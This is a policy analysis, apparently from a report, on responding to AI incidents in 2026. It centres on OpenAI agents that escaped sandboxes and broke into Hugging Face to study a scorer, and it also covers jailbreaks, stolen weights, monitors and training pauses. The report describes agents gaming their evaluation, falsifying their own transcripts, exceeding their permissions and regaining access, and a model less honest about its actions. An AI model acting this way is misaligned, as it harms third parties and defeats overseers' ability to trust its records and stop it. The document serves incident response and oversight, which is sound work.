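Only staff can answer some questions. For example, OpenAI's logs may show that on-call staff let a run continue on 27 June, but the staff would have to explain their advice. They may be reluctant to. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees need to know before an emergency that they are allowed to talk to the centre.

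Cloud providers' records become important when an agent leaves the developer's systems. In July the agents ran code in an outside sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. Such a company's records could show what the agents ran there and help investigators check the developer's logs.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face case is the best example so far of outsiders getting access after an incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, sent two staff members to OpenAI, and Redwood's chief scientist joined them. The joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by both METR and Redwood, describes the terms, findings and limits in unusual detail.

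The team reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, so this was an inquiry rather than an emergency response. OpenAI had planned to host the team for two days but invited it back twice, for six days in all. The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't be used to estimate what share of the agents took part. On the third visit the team received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

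With these records, they established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found the agents' motive, which Hugging Face could hardly have worked out from its own logs. Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete by the permitted method. These agents had discovered how to generate the correct answers within hours, but they believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had never switched on that check. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

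The same belief led agents to tamper with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to issue one command while a different one ran. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. But Wijk and colleagues caution that more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. A response centre can't treat an agent's transcript like a flight recording, because the agent may have been able to alter it.

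Several of the limits would matter a great deal in an emergency:

- *The model.* OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the main model, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team could not rerun a task to see whether the behaviour came back.
- *The data.* The investigators could request datasets but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- *The questions.* OpenAI's safeguards, its repairs and its own investigation were out of scope, as were the earlier incidents in training and the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure that continued after 13 July.
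- *The report.* OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work.

The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. One redaction they noted covered how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, which other developers might want to know to check their own models. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some judgement calls in the drafting. This is a drawback of access by invitation, even when both sides behave well. OpenAI separately hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so OpenAI chose both outside reviewers.

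Many transcripts were so long that the team had to use agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of the material. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The model made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had used a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The team saw no sign that the model was lying, but could not rule it out. A centre should be able to use a model from another developer to check the first model's analysis.

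The model's cyber filters initially hindered this work, much as commercial models' safeguards had blocked Hugging Face's staff in July. OpenAI supplied a version without them and raised the team's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute. In six days the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. At that price, 25 investigations would use up all of CAISI's $10 million budget from mid-2025.

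### Arrangements that could cover emergencies

CAISI has the broadest standing access of any US agency. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing before and after release and in classified settings, and developers frequently provide models with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. It can also draw on specialists from more than ten agencies through a task force whose founding members include the NSA and CISA, as described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

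The announcement does not mention incidents. Testing after release might include testing a model that has just misbehaved, but that would give CAISI only the second kind of access in the table, without the logs.

The UK's AISI also tests models by agreement with their developers, and no British law entitles it to a developer's records after an incident. It is better placed when agents misbehave during its own tests, because it has its own records. Wijk and colleagues cite an AISI report on one such case, in which another company's agents improvised a message board.

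Private evaluators have had deeper access than a test interface provides. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risks from agents they used internally. METR concluded that such agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which they run without their developer's knowledge or permission, but could not make them robust. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. A centre could use a review every several months to identify which systems to worry about, but not to find out what an agent did the night before.

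Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for months, would be closer at hand. In September Anthropic promised them access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide, October) reported that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training and speak to staff, but that the standards for access and reporting had not been settled. The first evaluator would be Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture.

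OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors can get model checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that this falls short of Altman's pledge. For a response centre, the timetable is a bigger limitation than the access. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, one of which is that models have not tried to subvert their developer during internal use. Investigating that claim should include looking at past incidents, but the published terms do not require the team to drop its work and respond to a new one.

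As the parties have publicly described them, none of these arrangements commits a developer to open its records when an incident happens. The September White House accord doesn't either, since it concerns outside assessment of companies' safety practices. METR began investigating Anthropic's incidents as well, again case by case. The simplest improvement would be to add an emergency clause to the existing agreements. It could require the developer to give named analysts the relevant transcripts within a day of a serious report, and a working copy of the model soon after. Embedded evaluators who already know the company's systems could help the analysts navigate them.

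### What to settle beforehand

Evidence can be lost before investigators seek access to it. In the Hugging Face case, resets of the agents' working environments had wiped parts of many transcripts, and the transcripts did not give the time of each action. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator rights over the system holding it by 19 July, so they could have edited it first. The investigators thought this unlikely. In October, METR argued in its *Updates* that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security systems.

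An agreement should require a developer that suspects an incident to immediately suspend automatic deletion and copy the logs to storage that no agent can reach. The developer should also have to save the exact model, its instructions and its tools. OpenAI took a sensible precaution by locking the research model away, but a sealed copy that could be run on an isolated machine would have been more useful to investigators.

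The centre needs staff whom developers have already agreed to admit, with security clearances if the case may involve classified information. It also needs secure rooms on the developers' premises and its own. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* described two precautions under discussion for embedded teams: having a company employee watch them work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second would suit a response centre badly, because its analysts have to notice when agents from two developers use the same trick, and they can't if each works with only one company. The centre could instead bar staff from joining a developer for some time after they leave the centre.

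Trade secrets are the hardest subject to negotiate, because the details of how a company trained a model may also explain why the model misbehaved. Reuters saw a contract that lets a developer stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without its consent. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are a reasonable compromise for a long report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

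Those rules would be too slow for warning a victim. The agreement could list what the centre may pass on immediately, such as server names, stolen accounts and the method of entry, and leave everything else to the slower process. It should also settle who pays if the centre's staff damage a system or leak a secret, because a developer's lawyers are likely to raise liability before they grant access.

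### The centre as a target

A developer could reasonably object that every outsider with access gives thieves another way in. METR's experience supports this. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, an attacker found a dashboard that a METR researcher had put online with a faulty login, and asked an agent running there for its access key. The key gave access only to public models, but the attacker used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use models heavily and produce many odd errors, and a response centre's usage would be at least as irregular.

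In May METR came under a sustained attack from hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models. They used agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving away passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database through a public website, and the database mistakenly contained some output from non-public models. An outside researcher found the exposed database and reported it. METR believes the attackers never discovered it and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

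A response centre that held secrets from every large developer would be a more attractive target than METR, so it should hold as little as possible. Weights can stay on the developer's premises, where analysts can use them under supervision, and the centre can store each case separately and delete what it no longer needs. METR already restricts internal access to sensitive material, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Such measures make theft less damaging, but they leave the centre more dependent on the developer, which could delay access or withhold a dataset. For most incidents that dependence is probably acceptable, since transcripts and interviews are more useful than a copy of the weights.

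When METR learned in May that attackers were targeting it, it switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. An evaluator can stop work for a few days, but a response centre that did so during an emergency would leave victims without help, and an attacker might provoke the shutdown for that reason. The centre needs backup systems, and a telephone line independent of both the main and backup systems, so that it can keep taking reports and issuing warnings while it checks its network for intruders.

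## Containing a dangerous capability that has leaked

Once analysts know what a model can do, the next step is to keep that capability away from people who would misuse it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict it within minutes. If thieves have copied the weights, investigators may still find some copies. Nobody can recall published weights, so in that case the centre has to protect the likely targets instead.

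### A jailbroken model on the developer's servers

An early plan for this case comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report for IAPS. It borrows four stages from cybersecurity:

1. *Prepare.* The developer works out what could go wrong, what would trigger a response and who may order it.
2. *Monitor.* Staff watch how people use the model and escalate worrying cases.
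3. *Execute.* The developer restricts the model, moves customers to fallback systems and alerts the authorities.
4. *Recover.* It repairs the model, restores service and reviews what happened.

The restrictions, which the report calls deployment corrections, range from blocking one user to destroying the model, and a developer can combine them. The table's last column gives the main drawback of each.

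| Correction | Examples | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Close abusers' accounts, admit only approved customers | Abusers can open new accounts |
| Limit frequency | Cap prompts per hour or the number of users | Slows legitimate work |
| Limit capabilities | Filter outputs, switch off fine-tuning, reduce autonomy | Filters also block harmless requests |
| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | Developer must know its customers |
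| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power, delete it | Breaks products that depend on the model |

In one of the report's invented cases, a company discovers that agents running on its model are taking part in a campaign to destabilise a small country. It cuts the number of prompts per hour for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It can exempt them only because it drew up a list of approved customers beforehand. Anthropic lacked a comparable check in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it suspended both models for all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

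The episode also suggests how long it takes to develop a new filter. Amazon researchers had got one of the models, Fable 5, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating an exploit. Within 18 days of the order, Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and blocked requests go to a weaker model. Anthropic later took several weeks to rewrite Fable 5's biology filter to let through more harmless requests. In the first hours of an incident, a developer therefore has to rely on closing accounts, narrowing access or withdrawing the model.

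The 99% figure applies to one known technique. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. The researchers combined simple methods that were already public. A centre should therefore have outside testers try variations on a jailbreak before it closes the case.

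Returning to an earlier version of the model is quick if the developer has kept it running, but the same jailbreak may work on that version too. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw several versions at once. Withdrawal is easiest soon after release. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them.

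Withdrawal may also achieve little. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, so a centre should run the comparison itself, preferably on the first day. If anyone can get the same help from a public model, there is little reason to cut off a service that hospitals use.

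Later work has made the IAPS scheme more specific. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes the corrections in a broader, layered defence and says they need predefined thresholds and continuous logging. But *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) found no detailed plans for incidents after release in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic announced a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. With several partners, it also began drafting a severity scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help hackers. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

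A shared scale would let a centre compare reports from different companies, but a developer that withdraws a model may still lose customers to a less careful competitor, a problem O'Brien and colleagues raised in 2023. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the centre could reduce this risk by asking all of them to restrict the same ability on the same day.

### Stolen weights

The IAPS corrections work only while the developer controls access to the model. Theft can also weaken other companies' safeguards. In another of the report's cases, people use one company's leaked model to write attacks on the filters of a second company's more capable model. The second company can't fix its filters fast enough and takes its model off the market. A centre that hears of a theft should therefore warn the other frontier developers at once.

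There is little time to stop the first copy from spreading. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. Over a connection that carries one gigabit a second, a thief can copy them in a little over two hours. But the thief also needs specialised chips to run a large model, and may have to rent them. This gives investigators a second chance to find the model:

- *The developer, within hours,* closes the route the thieves used, saves its logs and establishes which version they took.
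- *The centre, on the same day,* sends cloud providers and model-sharing platforms the thieves' known accounts and addresses, along with a digital fingerprint of each stolen file. The providers search their storage and suspend matching accounts without deleting the evidence.
- *Police and courts, over days or weeks,* seize machines and order hosting companies to remove copies.
- *The centre's analysts, for months afterwards,* send test prompts to suspicious online services and compare the answers with those of the original model.

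The fingerprint is the weakest part of this plan, because changing a single byte of the file changes its fingerprint. If the thieves compress or fine-tune the model, analysts have to compare its weights or behaviour instead. Providers may also be unable to inspect their customers' encrypted storage. No one except perhaps the police can stop thieves who own enough chips or rent them from a company that ignores the notice.

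Investigators can seize a copy but can't show that it was the last one. Seizing it may still give potential victims more time, especially if the thieves have not yet sold or shared the model. A search is most likely to succeed in the first hours, so California's failure to require prompt reports of stolen weights reduces its chances. Once the weights appear on a public file-sharing site, the centre should treat them as published.

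### How long defenders have

A centre can ask the developer and the large hosting platforms to stop distributing a dangerous open-weight model. This would deter some casual users, but other people would already have copies. The best time to prepare is earlier, when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability and no open model has it yet.

That period is short. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that when the UK's AISI looked at hacking in particular in July, it found that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed like US models released four to seven months earlier.

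The usual timetable for repairing software barely fits into this period. Researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days before they publish a flaw, or about 45 days from the release of a patch if one is ready sooner. A flaw patched near the end of the 90 days may stay secret for about 135 days, or four and a half months, by which time an open model may be able to find it.

The estimates are averages, so a particular ability may spread faster or slower. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, on 7 April 2026. A lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between early August and early November. But GLM-5.2, released in June, scored only 21.4 on ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. A centre should test each new open model for the ability rather than rely on the average lag.

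### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used its lead to give defenders access to Mythos Preview first, and did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations to search for flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and in June it extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

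Mythos found the 10,000 serious flaws in a month as part of this project, but repairs to open-source software were much slower. According to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported an estimated 530 serious bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Much of the 90-day period remained, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly to give them time to write patches. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

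Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's public ledger with its claims in September. Of 26,153 findings, fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer. The ledger marked 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Among the findings whose severity maintainers had also rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Withdrawn and duplicate findings outnumbered fixed ones, so Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its findings are genuine. Most of the reports are still open, so the ledger doesn't show who is right. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check his figures against the ledger.

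Mosk's results are more encouraging. He compared 13 large firms that had early access against Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. These firms mostly repair their own products, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers who handle reports from outside. This probably explains much of the difference between his findings and Garrity's.

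Mosk also found that the share of the firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. The share fell because more vulnerabilities were disclosed, while the number exploited did not change. The additional disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers, but the study provides no evidence that attacks became less common. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches.

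Early access also left out many defenders, including independent researchers. Those who had worked only on the 13 firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' products, so some of their effort moved to software that Mythos Preview had not reached. This shift was fortunate but unplanned. A response centre could list neglected software in advance and press the developer to give the maintainers early access, or money to pay people to write patches.

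### Protecting the targets

Power stations and hospitals often can't install a patch as soon as it is available. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to continuous operation, old equipment and limited opportunities for testing. For these operators, a warning should include steps that don't depend on a patch, such as taking a vulnerable machine off the internet, requiring a second form of identification at login and keeping full logs. The centre can test the leaked model on copies of widely used equipment to find out which operators to call first.

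Biological threats require different partners. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though she notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Someone who gets instructions from a leaked model still needs materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If analysts find that a model suggests ways around this screening, the centre could confidentially tell the companies what to look for and ask that a specialist review doubtful orders. Screening misses suppliers that skip it and laboratories that make their own DNA, but it can work whichever model the customer used.

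### Warning people when there is no fix

A public warning does harm when it helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose analysts find that a published model gives unusually good help with making a pathogen, and few other people have noticed. If the centre named the model publicly, potential misusers would learn which file to download, while most of the public could do nothing with the information. DNA synthesis companies could act on it, but the centre could notify them privately. If criminals are already using a model to break into water utilities, however, secrecy mostly protects the criminals, and the centre should warn every utility even if the news then becomes public.

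Anthropic's draft severity scale treats secrecy as protection. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for how easily attackers can obtain it, while a public technique gets the full score. This is reasonable for a few days, but less so as other people look for the same weakness. They can find it quickly: maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's vulnerability ledger before Anthropic reported them. Assessors may raise the rating when no fix is likely soon, but the scale doesn't require it.

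With no patch to wait for, the centre could divide disclosure into stages:

| When | Who hears | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Within hours | The developer and others whose models may share the weakness | The full method |
| The same day | Cloud providers, DNA companies or other likely targets | Signs of misuse and protective steps |
| Once the public can take useful precautions, or attacks are under way | Everyone | The danger and the precautions, without the method |
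| Once most targets have protection, or the method is widely known | Everyone | The full account |

When the warning concerns a software flaw, the public notice should soon follow the private one. Security researchers say AI can turn a new disclosure into a working exploit within hours, according to The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*. A message to thousands of utilities will probably leak, so it should contain only what they need to protect themselves.

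Without a fixed publication date like CERT/CC's, a developer could keep an embarrassing jailbreak secret indefinitely by saying it is still working on a filter. To prevent this, the centre could review each case every 45 days. At each review, the developer would have to explain what it had done since the last one, and the centre would decide whether secrecy still protected anyone. The centre should also publish the number of cases it is withholding and the age of the oldest, so that outsiders can see if temporary secrecy is becoming permanent.

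## Containing AI agents that act outside their instructions

An agent that has exceeded its instructions may still be working while analysts read the first report, whereas stolen weights do nothing until someone runs them. An agent built on a closed model depends on the developer's servers for every decision, so the developer can stop the agent everywhere by stopping the model. However, programs the agent has already started may keep running, and passwords it has copied will work until someone changes them.

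### Who can do what

Four parties share the work of containment:

- The developer stops the run, saves the logs and revokes every credential the agent held.
- Cloud and network providers suspend the accounts and machines the agent is using and block its connections.
- Victims close affected accounts, replace stolen passwords, and look for copied data and altered files.
- The response centre puts the others in touch and keeps a common record of each account, server and password, and of who has dealt with it.

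OpenAI's response in July shows some of the containment work that falls to a developer. OpenAI says that in the early hours of 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 file repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. They also reset compromised machines, began rebuilding the affected cluster and blocked all runs of the hacking test.

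The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July even though OpenAI had revoked their credentials once. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used keys that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Responders therefore have to replace the keys a system uses to issue credentials, and search shared storage for anything the agents have left there.

Providers should save a copy of any evidence before deleting it. If the outside storage company had simply wiped the account that the agents used in July, OpenAI might not have found the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two investigations.

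The victim of an incident involving AI agents may have to search for its data in public places as well as for damage inside its own systems. Axios reported that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also altered a private code repository, though the change never reached production, and copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

When a developer does not know that an agent is its own, only the providers and the victims can act. Hugging Face, for example, replaced two stolen credentials without knowing whose model had taken them. Meanwhile, the centre can look for the developer.

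All four parties would work faster from a plan written beforehand. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*, which ranks incident response playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities.

### Where the agent is running

| Situation | Who can stop the agent | Observed by November 2026? |
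|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer's systems | The developer | Yes, in July and September |
| On rented computers under a known account | The provider, the account holder and, for a closed model, the developer | In part |
| No known operator | Nobody directly; victims and network providers can block it | Only as a temporary puzzle for the victim |

A developer can now act quickly inside its own systems. OpenAI says that its "Control Room" can stop the model in a research workload from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order. Detection takes longer. When a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the records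 of the July incident through its new monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the monitors after studying that incident, so the test was unusually easy.

Human judgement adds to the delay. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore keep acting for an hour even if everyone follows the rules. A centre should ask developers to run drills that measure the whole time from detection to pause, since a 35-second switch saves little time if staff take an hour to decide to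 use it.

The July agents also launched part of the attack from a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal. The model stayed on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could still have stopped it. The Modal customer was a victim too, so closing the customer's whole account would have punished the wrong party. A provider would do better to isolate the one sandbox and phone the customer.

For several days Hugging Face could not identify the operator of an agent it was dealing with, but the agent did have one. An agent that runs on its own copy of a model, pays for its own computers and is controlled by nobody remains hypothetical. METR found that companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, though not robust ones, which is a reason to prepare for this scenario. The centre would have to search for the model much as it would for stolen weights, except that the model might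 move when a provider closed an account.

### The pauses of 2026

Stopping one run may not be enough if other runs use the same model. Several of the year's pauses therefore covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Some also covered inference, which means running a trained model.

| What stopped | When | What ended the pause |
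|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a model built for long tasks | Before a July post about it | New tests and safeguards, then limited access |
| OpenAI: frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | From July | Case-by-case checks; many workloads still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
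| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal inference of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs after agents attacked the new defences |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Disclosed 31 August; the training pause lasted several weeks | – |

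According to OpenAI, the first of these pauses began after a model often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox when it reached the limits, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. The company turned the failures into new tests and safeguards before restoring limited access. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since then, and had loosened the first version of its controls because they interrupted too much legitimate work.

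By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the hacking test, stopped the work of the whole family of research models behind most of the attack, and locked away their weights. Two days later it ended all training and inference of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. This late discovery is a good reason to keep a complete list of versions.

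The August pause covered only one stage of training for one group of models. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the measures Anthropic took that summer.

OpenAI spent the 11 days of the September pause attacking its own defences with teams of agents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's finding that agents could escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and reported those in other people's software to the maintainers. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was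 a security problem, and had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In a separate case that involved no break-in, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission.

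OpenAI itself decided when to begin and end each of its pauses. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. This arrangement let OpenAI stop within hours in September. It also meant that the people deciding whether it was safe to resume worked for, or governed, the company that the pause was delaying.

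### Why retraining is not a patch

Closing an agent's way out does not change the model, and engineers cannot remove the behaviour by deleting a line of code. OpenAI found that training had probably strengthened the behaviour behind the July attack. In one training task, an agent told to recreate a hidden program obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Over part of one training run that contributed to the main research model, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common, and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply.

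Developers can make the behaviour less likely without retraining. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI tested a model with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, and the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But the tendency could return if someone ran the model without those instructions and software.

Further training might change the model itself, or only make the behaviour rarer in the situations the training covers. OpenAI hopes to retrain GPT-6.1 Astra from its base model, the version from before reinforcement learning. This is reasonable if the original training after that point caused the problem, but the company will have to test the result as though it were a new model.

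Such tests need many runs. Suppose a retrained model still breaks its limits in one run out of 1,000, and that the runs are independent. A tester who watches 300 runs has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the behaviour at least once. A developer that then ran the model a million times could expect about 1,000 breaches.

Tests of a retrained model also need to include unsolved tasks and give the model a long time to work. The July hacking test had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. A retrained model that behaves well on short, solvable tasks has therefore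 not been tested under the conditions that caused most of the trouble.

### What could justify a restart

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

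*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for training frontier AI, which cover technical safeguards, project management and incident investigation. Several senior managers would review the documents for a training run, and each could veto it. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model to undo its effects.

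A response centre could turn these ideas, together with the year's experience, into a list of what it wants to see before it supports a restart:

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The way out is closed | Equally capable agents try for days and fail | A later model may find another route |
| The model is less inclined to break its limits | Old and new versions attempt long and impossible tasks | The model may recognise a test |
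| Monitors would notice a recurrence | They catch staged incidents that their designers have not seen | The next incident may look different |
| Staff can stop it in time | Unannounced drills | Agents may already have reached other systems |
| No version is missing | A full list of saved versions, derived models and their uses | The list depends on the developer's records |

OpenAI's published reasons for resuming on 1 October mostly concern containment, monitoring and shutdown. They offer much less evidence that the models had become less inclined to break out. That may be acceptable for training on machines with no internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it can't yet rely on the model's alignment. Alignment matters much more once employees use the model with real tools. *Clear, Compelling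 Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case for "a given context", and by that standard a case for restarting training would not justify using the model elsewhere.

Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but wants developers to count any forbidden action a model attempts as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it. He is right about restarts in particular, because safeguards are usually stronger after a pause. Successful escapes may then become rarer while the model tries just as often, and only a count of attempts would show that the model itself had not changed.

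Someone outside the company should check the evidence. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. A centre could send analysts to repeat the original tests, which would take far less time than a new review.

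### A general shutdown switch

Some politicians would go further and require every advanced AI system to have a kill switch. NDTV, summarising an Axios report, reported that the idea had support in both American parties and parts of the industry, although experts questioned whether shutting down all AI systems would be practical. The term can mean anything from a developer's ability to stop one model to the technical and legal machinery to halt frontier AI development worldwide.

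A stop switch clearly works within a single developer. OpenAI built its Control Room into the infrastructure that runs its models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own stop button. The usual objections to such switches have little force against a rule requiring every developer to have and test something similar.

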